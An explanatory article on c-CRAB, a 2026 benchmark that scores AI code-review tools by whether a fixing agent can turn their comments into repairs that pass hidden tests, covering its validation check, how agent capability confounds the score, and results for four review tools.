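# Checking that a coding agent can resolve benchmark instances, so that failures reflect the feedback

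## How code review is scored by the repairs it leads to

In automated code review, software, now usually a large language model with some tools, reads a proposed change to a program and comments on its faults. Comparing these review tools requires scoring their comments. Researchers have moved from simpler scoring methods to a recent one in which a coding agent revises the code using the comment, and a test checks whether the revision is right. If the test fails, the fault may lie in the comment, the agent or the test. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, therefore kept only those items in their benchmark, c-CRAB, that the agent could repair when given a human reviewer's original comment.

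### Pull requests, coding agents and hidden tests

Developers on the code-hosting site GitHub propose changes through pull requests. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the same project) into another. It includes a description, a history of the edits and a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Other developers comment on the diff, the author revises the code, and someone merges the result. A comment can concern a single line, a file or the whole change. GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request* lists questions and praise alongside suggested changes, so a comment need not report a fault.

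A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to search a project's files, edit them, run commands and read the output until it considers the task done. Claude Code and Codex are well-known examples, and both can review code. Coding agents have multiplied the amount of code that needs review, and Zhang and colleagues describe human review as the new bottleneck.

The usual way to test a coding agent comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a set of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. Each problem, or instance, pairs a GitHub issue, typically a bug report or a feature request, with the pull request that resolved it. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix. It must change the code so that certain tests pass, without seeing those tests. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes two kinds of test: those that fail before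 the fix and pass afterwards, and those that pass both before and after, which catch repairs that break something else.

One instance comes from the algebra library SymPy, where the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test calls the function on that input and compares the result with the correct expression. The test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, as required. The failure shows that the test detects the fault, and the pass shows that at least one repair satisfies the test, though not that every correct repair would.

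A bug fix often comes with a test that its author wrote, but a reviewer who spots a problem usually just writes a sentence or two about it. Early benchmarks for code review therefore compared a tool's comment with the human reviewer's.

### Scoring a comment by its resemblance to a human's

Zhang and colleagues show the difficulty with a pull request to python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots. The change adds a check that rejects keyboard layouts with more than two dimensions. A valid layout is a list of rows, and each row is a list of buttons. The new line checks whether `keyboard[0][0]`, the first button of the first row, is itself a sequence. If a caller passes `[1]` by mistake, the first "row" is the number 1, which has no first element, so Python raises an error when the function should have returned False.

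The human reviewer objected that "we haven't yet established that the rows are sequences" and gave `[1]` as an input that would raise an exception. Codex, reviewing the same change, wrote that `keyboard[0][0]` "is accessed before validating shape/contents" and listed `[]`, `[[]]` and `[1]` as inputs that could crash it. The two comments report the same fault and even share an example. Zhang and colleagues scored the pair with four common metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 100:

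| Metric | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Runs of up to four words that occur in both comments | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both contain in the same order | 7.02 |
| chrF | Short runs of characters | 20.74 |
| Embedding similarity | Numerical representations of the two texts | 54.59 |

The zero follows from how BLEU is computed. For each length n from one to four, let pₙ be the share of n-word runs in the generated comment that also occur in the human one. The score is BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ), where the wₙ are weights and BP is a penalty for generated comments shorter than the human one. Apart from the penalty, the score is a weighted geometric mean of the pₙ, so it is zero if any pₙ is zero. Two comments with no four-word run in common therefore score zero in the plain version of the metric, even if they make the same point.

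Embedding similarity was meant to compare texts by meaning rather than wording. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that the vectors of texts with related meanings tend to point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for review comments because word overlap was often inaccurate. Embedding similarity does better than the other metrics on the Telegram pair, but its score of 54.59 is neither a clear match nor a clear miss. Zhang and colleagues point out that phrasing still affects the vectors.

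A single chosen example proves only that such failures happen, but *DeepCRCEval* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to distrust scores based on similarity to human comments. Lu and colleagues sampled 100 human comments from each of two widely used datasets and found that fewer than 10% were of high quality as models for an automated reviewer. Some, such as "remove this line" or "why do we need this", would fit almost any code. A programmer can ask a human reviewer what they meant, but the tools that Lu and colleagues studied produce one comment and stop. A tool that reproduced such remarks word for word would get a perfect score for text similarity without helping the programmer.

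Another approach is to check whether the tool commented in the right place, regardless of what the comment says. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives 70% of its location score for naming the right file, 15% for closeness to the right line and 15% for landing in the right block of changed lines. A comment anywhere in the right file scores at least 0.715 out of 1, because even a distant line number earns a tenth of the closeness credit. A comment on exactly the right line scores 1 on location even if it is praise. The benchmark combines the location score with BLEU-4, a model trained to predict which reviews developers act on, and a language model as judge.

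Using a language model as judge is now the main alternative to tests. The judge reads the generated comment, usually next to the human comment or a description of the known bug, and decides whether they match or how good the comment is. Differences in wording cause it little trouble. Zhang and colleagues object that verdicts vary with the prompt and from run to run, and that a judge may accept too loose a match. In their example, a change to the analytics platform PostHog added a database field with a limit of 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit. Claude Code commented that 200 characters might be too few, but suggested 400, or a note documenting the limit. A language model judged that both comments raised the same concern. That judgment is reasonable given the question, but the two comments lead to different code.

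Results from late 2026 partly qualify the complaint about unreliability. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had three language models judge the same comments. The judges agreed on which review tools scored higher, but not on how high the scores were. One of them matched the majority of three expert developers on 71.7% of 60 reviews. Pairwise agreement among the experts was itself only 0.48 to 0.75, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the question rather than the judge.

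Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, got much more consistent verdicts. They asked a panel of three models only whether a finding matched a known bug, and took the majority vote. On 40 samples, agreement with human annotators reached a kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Agreement between the judges was 0.95. When the question is this narrow, inconsistency alone is no longer enough reason to reject model judges.

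A match does not measure the quality of the repair. Pereira and colleagues say that their main score measures detection and is not comparable with the rates at which agents resolve SWE-bench issues. A tool can find the fault and still recommend a poor repair, as Claude Code did for PostHog.

### Scoring a comment by its effect

c-CRAB replaces text comparison with an experiment. For the Telegram case, a language model turned the human reviewer's comment into a short test that calls the function on `[1]` and requires it to return False without raising an exception. The code in the pull request fails this test. A coding agent then revised the code using Codex's comment, and the revised code passed. Codex therefore gets credit for the comment, even though the comment's BLEU-4 score is zero.

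The same procedure applies to every instance, which here consists of a pull request and one or more tests, each made from a human comment:

1. The review tool reads the pull request and writes its comments.
2. A separate coding agent, the fixing agent, receives the code and those comments, but not the tests, and revises the code.
3. The hidden tests run on the revised code, and the share that pass is the review tool's score on that instance.

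For PostHog, by contrast, the revision based on Claude Code's comment failed, because the test checks for `TextField` in the source code and the revision set a longer limit instead. The test therefore distinguishes two comments that the judge had treated as equivalent. It requires the human reviewer's fix, which is stricter than requiring the tool to notice the problem.

The human comment is no longer a text to imitate, but it still determines what the test checks. Yang and colleagues object to this whole family of benchmarks for that reason, arguing that human comments can be arbitrary or too narrow and that a tool gets no credit for finding a real bug the reviewer missed. Running code does not answer that objection, so the choice of comments for the benchmark matters a good deal.

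Zhang and colleagues took their instances from SWE-CARE, the dataset that Guo and colleagues had built for CodeFuse-CR-Bench. Guo and colleagues started with the 1,000 most-starred Python projects on GitHub, kept the active ones with at least 1,500 pull requests, and collected merged pull requests that closed an issue. They looked for comments that had some effect, such as a later change to the lines in question or a discussion that ended as resolved. Two experienced developers then discarded instances whose comments only gave thanks, requested formatting changes or asked questions that suggested no change. The published benchmark has 601 instances from 70 projects. Zhang and colleagues began with 671 pull requests and 1,313 comments from the dataset, and filtered these much further.

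Scoring feedback by its effect predates c-CRAB and is not specific to code. In January 2025, *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues) applied it to critiques of worked solutions in mathematics and other subjects. An earlier benchmark, CriticBench, asked a model for a critique and a verdict on whether the solution was correct, and counted the critique as good whenever the verdict was right. A critique could therefore pass by rightly calling a solution wrong, even if it blamed a step that was fine. Tang and colleagues had graduate students read critiques produced in this way, and the students rated 30.1% of them as low quality. Most of these, 26.0% of all critiques, had a correct verdict, so CriticBench would have accepted them. They made up almost a third of the 81.3% of critiques that had a correct verdict.

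RealCritic instead asks for a critique followed by a corrected solution, and checks the correction. Its eight tasks all have definite answers, so a correction is easy to mark even though there is no answer key for critiques. Tang and colleagues define performance as E[I(y_correction)], the average over questions of an indicator that equals 1 when the corrected answer is right and 0 otherwise. The critique's quality therefore affects the score only through the correction.

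RealCritic differs from c-CRAB in two ways. About half of the ready-made solutions that models had to critique in RealCritic were already correct, so a model could score around 50% by changing nothing. Under c-CRAB's fail-then-pass rule, unrevised code scores zero because it fails every test. RealCritic also has the same model write both the critique and the correction, so the model could ignore its critique and solve the problem afresh. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt to discourage this, and 98% of the 100 critiques that annotators inspected followed the intended order of critique and then correction. Even so, the score reflects both skill at criticism and skill at solving problems.

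c-CRAB gives the repair to a separate fixing agent, the same one for every review tool, so a tool cannot earn marks by being good at repairs itself. But its comments now reach the test only through another system's work, and such systems differ a great deal. OpenAI reported in 2024 that one model, GPT-4, solved anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% of a subset of SWE-bench depending on its scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and runs its loop. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark of this kind measures a model together with its tools and scaffold. When repairs decide the score of a review, the measurement also includes the fixing agent, with a model and a scaffold of its own.

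## Why a failed repair does not show that the feedback was bad

When the hidden test fails after a repair, the review tool's comment may not be the cause. The comment affects the test result only through the fixing agent's work, and the result looks the same whether the comment, the agent or the test was at fault.

In each run of the study *Autonomous Code Review*, one model wrote a patch for a GitHub issue, a model from another company reviewed the patch, and the first model decided which findings to act on. Of the 40 runs that finished, 36 began with a patch that failed the hidden test, and all 36 still failed after the review. Adam Shakhabov, who ran the study, warns against concluding that the reviewers found nothing. The first model may have rejected a correct finding, or the finding may have concerned something the test did not cover. For nine of the 12 issues, the models had also seen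 only the issue's title, so the reviewer had little way of knowing what the code was supposed to do. No run on those nine issues passed before or after the review.

How far a failure reflects the review depends on what else causes failures, and how often.

### Causes of a failed repair

Five things can go wrong between the pull request and the test result:

- The comment missed the issue. The review tool found nothing, or found a different fault, so the agent had nothing to work from.
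- The comment was unclear. It pointed to the right fault but left out something the agent needed, such as what the code should do instead.
- The agent could not carry out the comment. It edited the wrong place, broke something else, ran out of budget or decided that the comment was mistaken.
- The test rejected a correct fix. An overly strict test demands details, such as a particular function name, that nobody told the agent.
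- The environment broke. A package failed to install, a connection dropped or the program running the benchmark crashed.

Only a missed issue and an unclear comment are faults of the review, and even these can be hard to distinguish from other causes of failure. A strong agent may understand a terse comment that a weaker one does not, so clarity depends partly on the reader. In the PostHog case, the test was too strict if the longer limit that Claude Code suggested is a reasonable fix; otherwise, the comment was wrong. Running the code cannot settle this, because someone first has to decide what counts as correct.

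Eight of Shakhabov's 48 planned runs never produced a final test result. Five stopped when a model's reply failed a format check, two stopped because a request to a model had no known outcome, and the program running the experiment interrupted the last one. Shakhabov reported all eight separately from the failures. A benchmark that recorded only passes would have counted them as failed repairs, and so as bad reviews.

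### Task validity and outcome validity

Other benchmarks for agents have run into versions of the same problem. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined 17 widely used ones and drew up a checklist based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark sets out to measure. Outcome validity means that a positive result, such as a passed test, truly indicates success at the task. A rigorous benchmark needs both equivalences:

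target capability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive result

τ-bench, which simulates customer service, lacked task validity. Some of its requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable airline ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, without applying any ticketing rules. SWE-bench Verified, the subset of SWE-bench that human developers screened, had flaws in outcome validity because its tests miss some edge cases, so a wrong patch can pass. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed in detail, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

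c-CRAB tests whether a review tool can find and explain faults in a pull request by giving its feedback to a coding agent and running a hidden test on the agent's repair. This assumes that the agent repairs the fault correctly if and only if the tool has this capability, and that the test passes if and only if the repair is correct. The first equivalence fails when the agent cannot carry out a clear comment, or when it would have repaired the fault without any help. The second fails when an overly strict test rejects a correct repair.

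Zhu and colleagues wrote the checklist for agents that do the work themselves, so it does not cover a second agent that helps to produce the score. For the nearest equivalent, the tools and environment that a benchmark supplies, the checklist recommends an automatic oracle solver, a program that solves each task and so helps to show that the task is set up correctly. In a similar step, the validation check, Zhang and colleagues gave the fixing agent the human reviewer's original comment (the reference comment) and kept only the items whose tests then passed. A pass shows that at least one comment leads to a passing repair, so the item is not impossible for that agent.

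### The probability that the feedback was at fault

A simple probability model shows how much the fixing agent matters. Let q be the share of reviews that contain the information needed for the repair. Let a be the probability that the hidden test passes when the review contains that information, and b the probability when it does not. Both a and b reflect the effects of everything after the review, including the agent's work, the test and the environment.

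Take 1,000 reviews with q = 0.4, a = 0.5 and b = 0.05. Of the 400 reviews that contain the needed information, half lead to a failed repair, which makes 200 failures. Of the 600 that do not, 95% lead to a failed repair, which makes 570. There are 770 failures in all, and the feedback was bad in 570 of them, or 74%. In general, by Bayes' rule:

P(bad feedback | failure) = (1 − q)(1 − b) / [(1 − q)(1 − b) + q(1 − a)]

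If a rises to 0.9, good reviews lead to 40 failures instead of 200. The total number of failures falls to 610, and the probability that a failure reflects bad feedback rises to 93%.

The same relation is easier to see in terms of odds. Before the test runs, the odds that a review is bad are (1 − q)/q, or 1.5 to 1 in this example. A failure multiplies those odds by (1 − b)/(1 − a), which is 1.9 when a is 0.5 and 9.5 when a is 0.9. If a were no higher than b, the factor would be at most 1, and a failure would not be evidence against the review.

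The share of tests that a review tool passes is qa + (1 − q)b, so it too depends on the agent. The table compares a weaker review tool (q = 0.4) with a stronger one (q = 0.8), keeping b at 0.05:

| q | a | Tests passed | Failures due to bad feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 23% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 39% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 41% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 73% | 70% |

A weak agent lowers the stronger tool's score more, so the problem grows as review tools improve. With a = 0.5, about two thirds of the stronger tool's failures have nothing to do with its reviews. Scores from different fixing agents are also not comparable. The stronger tool with the weaker agent scores 41%, almost the same as the weaker tool with the stronger agent. If both tools use the same agent, the expected ranking is right as long as a is greater than b. The gap between their scores is (q₁ − q₂)(a − b), which here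 is 18 points with the weaker agent and 34 with the stronger one. On a benchmark with a few hundred tests, chance can hide the smaller gap much more easily.

The validation check is meant to raise a, and it does so by removing from the benchmark the items on which the agent failed even with the reference comment. These are mostly items where a is low. The agent itself does not change.

The model is simplified. A real comment may contain half of what the agent needs, and the value of a differs from item to item. The value of b also covers both useless comments and misleading ones, which can be worse than no comment. For example, *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) kept one repair agent fixed and changed the source of its feedback. The feedback consisted of tests that another agent had written from the issue. The repair agent resolved 61.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without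 these tests and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model. With tests from the same small model that the repair agent used, it resolved 57.3%. Only 22.2% of the small model's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference repair, so the agent was often working towards the wrong target.

### How often agents fail on good feedback

Researchers have measured how far *a* falls short of 1 by keeping one half of the loop fixed and changing the other. An early example is *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), which studied models that debug their own programs. GPT-4 tried to repair 40 programs that it had written and that had failed their tests, using either its own explanation of the error or one from a human programmer. Sixteen participants wrote two explanations for each program, and GPT-4 made 25 attempts from every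 explanation. With GPT-4's own explanations, 33.3% of the repairs passed, compared with 52.6% with the human ones. On the hardest problems, from programming competitions, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%.

Olausson and colleagues concluded that poor feedback was holding self-repair back, but 47.4% of the repairs failed even with human feedback. They read the 80 human explanations quickly and judged only 7 inaccurate. Even if every repair based on those seven had failed, those repairs would account for less than a fifth of the failures. Some of the other explanations were probably too vague to be useful, but it seems likely that GPT-4 often failed to turn a sound explanation into working code.

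In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the feedback so good that any remaining error would usually come from the model receiving it. A solver model answered questions from nine datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and multiplication of long numbers. After each wrong answer, a second model wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. In the strongest version of the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback. A filter removed the final answer from it. The solver then tried again, given all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, for up to 10 rounds.

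Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, even the best solvers ended 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using the feedback fully. Jiang and colleagues then had another model sort the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, still made after the last round on four of the nine sets. Resistance to feedback, where the solver failed to use clear and accurate feedback properly, explained between 62.8% and 100% of these errors. Poor feedback explained at most 30.8%. Human annotators also labelled some samples, and their labels agreed with the model's 96% of the time.

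These percentages describe only the errors that remained, which were sometimes few. The AIME set has 30 problems, so its 100% refers to a handful of answers. The solvers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 models, date from early 2025 or before, and current coding agents run on models several generations newer. None of the nine sets involved revising code. Jiang and colleagues also found little overlap between the questions on which different solvers got stuck, so the difficulty did not lie in the questions alone. That finding may still apply to coding agents.

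*OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task closer to code review, in which a coding agent receives an issue, a failed patch and a review of that patch, and has to write a better patch. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reviews with access to both the failed patch and the correct one, and was instructed not to refer to the correct one directly. Although the reviewer had seen the correct patch, the best model on Python tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed only 67.9% of them, and the best model on Java and C++ tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1, passed only 44.3% and 22.7%. Sonwane and colleagues inspected only a subset of the reviews by hand, so some reviews may well have been incomplete.

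Every model in *OmniCode* received the same reviews, so the differences between their results come from how well they made repairs. Across the five models, pass rates on this task and on ordinary bug fixing had a correlation of 0.92, averaged over the three languages, so a model's success with a review depended largely on its general repair ability. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found in *Asuka-Bench* that models differ substantially in their ability to repair web projects from feedback. The strongest model completed 52% of the projects after three rounds.

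A repair can also fail because the agent runs out of budget. Sonwane and colleagues allowed each run $2. On the Java review tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often spent this before it had written a patch, and it produced one in only 30.4% of cases. It passed 20.3% of all the tasks, but 66.8% of those for which it produced a patch. The higher figure probably overstates the model's ability, since easier tasks are more likely to finish within the budget. Even so, if these repairs had been used to score the reviews, failures caused by the spending limit would have counted against the reviewer. This result is relevant to c-CRAB because its fixing agent, Claude Code, runs on the same model.

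Correct reviews do not always lead to correct fixes, even in small programs, which are much easier to navigate than large projects. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested the fixes that a model reviewer proposed after rightly rejecting buggy programs. The share of fixes that passed ranged from 68.0% on MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises with extra tests, to 98.5% on a set of Java programs. The reviewer wrote the fixes itself, so the failures did not come from another agent misunderstanding its comments.

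The same problem appears when models correct images. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade et al., 2026) studies systems in which one model, the critic, says what is wrong with a generated picture and another model edits it. Its benchmark records exactly which requirement each faulty picture violates, so the researchers could generate correct editing instructions automatically. These instructions had to include more than the recorded diagnosis. For example, "expected handbag≥4, found 2" identifies the fault, but the editor also needs to know how many handbags to add and how many the picture should end up with. A code review comment can likewise identify a fault correctly but leave unclear what to change.

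The same editor repaired 226 of 1,324 faulty pictures when given an ordinary critic's instructions and 512 when given the correct ones. The other 61% stayed faulty even with the correct instructions. For a newer image generator, the share was 68%. Agarwal and colleagues call this share the editor gap, and better diagnosis alone would not close it. They add that each correct instruction is only one of several valid ones. Of the 226 pictures repaired with the ordinary critic's instructions, 56 stayed faulty with the correct ones. A failure with a correct instruction therefore does not prove that the editor could not make the repair.

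### Values of a and b for current agents

Recent coding agents do much better when the feedback is explicit. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. Most broke a project rule, for example by making data-handling code depend on code for web pages. Claude Code worked on each pull request five times alone and five times with findings from a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a defect and the goal of the repair, but no patch. A run counted as a repair only if all the planted defects were gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

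| Model in Claude Code | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

The right-hand column is an estimate of a, and the middle column is a rough estimate of b. Both estimates need some caution, partly because Wynter's company makes the checker. The agents with findings could also make a second attempt if problems remained, and the checker alerted them when they had deleted a new file. The agents working alone had instructions to review the change and fix whatever they found, but a fixing agent given a useless comment might not look as hard for problems.

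With these values and q = 0.4, the probability that a failure reflects bad feedback is 78% for Haiku, 89% for Sonnet and 92% for Fable. Fable's result is nearly as high as in the earlier example with a = 0.9, even though b is now 0.45 instead of 0.05. A high b weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure.

The value of b depends heavily on whether the agent can see the fault for itself. When the defect was visible in the code alone, Wynter's agents repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs without findings. When the defect broke an architectural rule, they repaired it in 5 to 19 of 45 runs without findings and 35 to 45 with them. (These counts do not require the code to compile.) The value of b also depends on the model. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to difficult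 chat requests and asked models to improve the answers. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it, a gain of only 9.3 percentage points. The much smaller Qwen3-8B corrected 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it.

Human review comments are often less explicit than the findings in Wynter's experiment. When Zhang and colleagues gave their fixing agent the 481 reference comments in c-CRAB, before any items were removed, it passed the tests for 234 of them (49%). The failures were due to a mix of unclear comments, agent errors and overly strict tests. Taken together, they put the value of *a* close to 0.5 on the full set. For a review tool with *q* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.05, about one failure in four on that set would have had a cause other than the tool's review.

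## How the validation check works in the c-CRAB benchmark

Zhang and colleagues turned pull requests and comments into a benchmark in four stages, the last of which is the validation check. The table shows what remained after each stage. The percentages are shares of the comments that entered that stage.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Comments left | Comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 671 | 1,313 | |
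| Filtering comments | 410 | 595 | 718 (55%) |
| Building environments | 410 | 595 | 0 |
| Turning comments into tests | 339 | 481 | 114 (19%) |
| Validating with a coding agent | 184 | 234 | 247 (51%) |

Only 18% of the comments and 27% of the pull requests reached the final benchmark. Filtering removed more comments than any other step, but it did so before they had tests. The validation check removed 247 comments that already had tests.

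The starting set is larger than the 601 instances that Guo and colleagues describe. The dataset card from inclusionAI, which publishes the data, lists 671 in the main test set, so Zhang and colleagues probably started with all of them. Each instance uses the code from one commit, a saved state of the project partway through the pull request. Guo and colleagues scored the commits in each pull request on several criteria and took the highest-scoring one. Signs that reviewers' comments had led to changes were among the most heavily weighted criteria. The code under review is therefore unfinished, and the project's history also contains a later version.

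### Filtering comments

Zhang and colleagues wanted only comments whose point a test could check. Two of them independently labelled a random sample of 100 comments and settled disagreements by discussion. A high-quality comment had to identify a specific, objectively verifiable problem in the patch that the author could act on. They then adjusted a prompt for GPT-5.2 until its labels for the same 100 comments reached a chosen precision (the share of comments GPT-5.2 accepted that the human labellers had also accepted). GPT-5.2 sorted the remaining comments with that prompt.

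Guo and colleagues had already removed thanks, formatting requests and vague questions, but GPT-5.2 rejected more than half of the remaining comments. Many of the rejected comments may have been sensible. For example, a reviewer can be right that a design will be hard to extend, even if there is no obvious test for that.

A precision target limits how many bad comments get through, but not how many good ones the model rejects. Zhang and colleagues do not report the threshold. They tuned the prompt on the same sample they used to measure its precision, so it may well have been less precise on the other comments. They acknowledge that some borderline comments probably remained, and rely on the later stages to catch them.

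### Building environments

Old code has to be tested with the software that the project used at the time, so Zhang and colleagues built a Docker image for each pull request. A Docker image is a package containing an operating system, the project's code and the libraries it depends on. Scripts fetched the project, switched to the commit under review and identified the required libraries from files such as `pyproject.toml`.

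Older pull requests caused installation problems because some projects had specified a library without a version, or with only a minimum version, so a fresh installation could bring in a much newer release that no longer worked with the code. In these cases, a coding agent identified suitable versions and replaced the installation script. All 410 pull requests passed this stage, so a later repair is unlikely to fail because of installation, although a run can still crash for other reasons.

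### Turning comments into tests

GPT-5.2 also wrote the tests. For each comment, it received the comment's text, the part of the diff the comment referred to, and the full affected file, both as it was under review and after the author had addressed the issue. Each test then ran on both versions of the project and had to fail on the earlier one and pass on the later one, which is the fail-then-pass requirement.

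A first attempt often has simple faults, such as a wrong import or a check that gives the same result on both versions of the code. GPT-5.2 therefore received the error messages and had up to three attempts in total to produce a valid test. It did not produce one for 114 comments. This stage should also remove comments that the code's author ignored, since the later code would still have the problem. The starting set may contain some of these, because Guo and colleagues accepted comments in discussions that GitHub had only marked as outdated or collapsed.

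After this stage, each of the 481 remaining comments had a test that the project's own revision passed. But GPT-5.2 had seen that revision when it wrote the test, whereas a fixing agent would have only the comment to guide it. The fail-then-pass requirement therefore cannot show that the comment contains enough information for an agent to write a repair that passes the test.

### The validation check

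To find out whether it does, Zhang and colleagues gave each comment to the fixing agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a comment c and its test t, the procedure is:

1. Start with the code under review, on which t fails.
2. Give the agent the patch under review, the relevant file context and c. Keep t hidden.
3. Let the agent revise the code.
4. Run t on the revised code.
5. If t passes, keep c and t in the benchmark.
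6. If t fails and the agent has attempts left, let it try again. If it has none left, discard c and t.

The test must stay hidden because an agent that could read it might write whatever code the test accepts. Sometimes the comment doesn't describe the whole fix, and the agent has to work out the rest. In the Telegram case, the human reviewer warned only that the input `[1]` would raise an exception. To pass the test, an agent working from the comment has to infer from the surrounding code that the function should reject the input by returning False.

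The only requirement for success is that the test t passes. The agent's revision does not have to resemble the project's own. SWE-bench also runs the project's other tests to check whether the agent broke something else, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe doing this.

The c-CRAB paper also does not specify how many attempts the agent had. It mentions "a fixed number of attempts", and the limit of three applies only to writing tests. More attempts make the check easier to pass. If the agent succeeds with a particular comment three times in ten and its attempts are independent, the comment has a 30% chance of passing the check with one attempt and a 66% chance with three.

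Zhang and colleagues refer to keeping or discarding "instances", but they describe an agent that uses one comment to try to pass one test, so a pull request with several comments can presumably keep some comments and lose others. The check left 155 pull requests with no comments, and these dropped out of the benchmark.

The loss of 247 comments is large for a stage that comes after so much filtering. All 247 had passed GPT-5.2's screening and had a test that the project's own code passed. Zhang and colleagues do not break the number down by cause, so it is not clear how many comments were uninformative and how many were too hard for the agent.

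### The reasons for the check

Zhang and colleagues want to be able to attribute a failed test to "the quality of the review feedback rather than limitations of the coding agent". The agent has already used the human comment to repair the code well enough to pass the test. If it fails with a review tool's comments, the obvious difference is the comments, since the code, test and agent are the same.

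They return to the problem when discussing internal validity, which is whether a result has the cause the researchers think it has. They concede that results may reflect the agent's capability as well as the quality of the reviews, but respond that they validated every item with a human comment and used the same agent for validation and evaluation, which "ensures that all retained instances are solvable".

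The same agent has to do both the validation and the evaluation because a pass is evidence about the agent that achieved it. If a stronger agent had done the validation, the benchmark would have included items that the evaluation agent could not repair even with the human comment. Its failures on those items would have counted against the review tools.

The check also makes up for some weaknesses of the earlier stages. If GPT-5.2 accepted a comment too vague to act on, the fixing agent will probably fail with it, and the comment will be dropped from the benchmark. But because the only result is pass or fail, the check cannot distinguish comments that nobody could have followed from comments that only this agent could not follow, and it removes both.

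### How a review tool gets its score

In the evaluation, the fixing agent works from the review tool's comments instead of the human reviewer's, and the hidden tests run on the result. If Tᵢ is the set of tests for instance i, and P̂ᵢ is the code after the agent's revision, the score for that instance is:

sᵢ = |{t ∈ Tᵢ : t(P̂ᵢ) = PASS}| / |Tᵢ|

The score for an instance is the fraction of its tests that the revision passes. A pull request with two tests scores 0.5 if the revision passes one of them. The benchmark has 234 tests spread over 184 pull requests, so at least 134 pull requests must have exactly one test, and the score for an instance is usually 0 or 1.

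Zhang and colleagues describe the overall score as the "aggregate test pass rate across benchmark instances". This appears to be the share of all 234 tests that passed, rather than an average of the sᵢ, because the published percentages match that share. Claude Code's 32.1%, for example, is 75 out of 234. A pull request with three tests therefore counts three times as much as one with a single test.

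The score measures recall, the share of problems raised by human reviewers that the tool's comments led the agent to fix. It does not count real problems that the tool found but the reviewers missed, and it does not directly penalize false reports.

Yang and colleagues summarise c-CRAB as measuring whether a separate agent "can turn a review into a test-passing repair". Zhang and colleagues usually leave the agent out and describe the same score as the extent to which tools identify the issues that human reviewers found. Their main justification for this is the validation check.

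The conditions of the check differ somewhat from those of the evaluation. In the check, the agent works from a single comment known to concern the tested issue. In the evaluation, it receives the tool's whole review, which for some tools averages more than seven comments per pull request, and has to decide what to do about all of them. The check also allows repeated attempts, while Zhang and colleagues mention none in the evaluation. An agent that passed the check on a later attempt could fail in the evaluation with an equally good comment.

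### Results for four review tools

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, the commercial tool Devin Review and the open-source PR-Agent. They divided the tests into 42 behavioural tests, which run the code and check what it does, and 192 structural tests, which inspect the source text or the available functions for the desired change.

| Reviewer | All tests passed (of 234) | Behavioural tests passed (of 42) | Structural tests passed (of 192) | Comments written | Comments per pull request |
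|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 75 (32.1%) | 16 | 59 | 1,336 | 7.3 |
| Devin Review | 58 (24.8%) | 13 | 45 | 1,344 | 7.3 |
| PR-Agent | 54 (23.1%) | 16 | 38 | 524 | 2.8 |
| Codex | 47 (20.1%) | 16 | 31 | 324 | 1.8 |
| Human reviewers | 234 (100%) | 42 | 192 | 234 | 1.3 |

The human score is 100% because the validation check removed every comment that would have lowered it. The scores for the four tools are from March 2026, and all four tools have probably changed since then.

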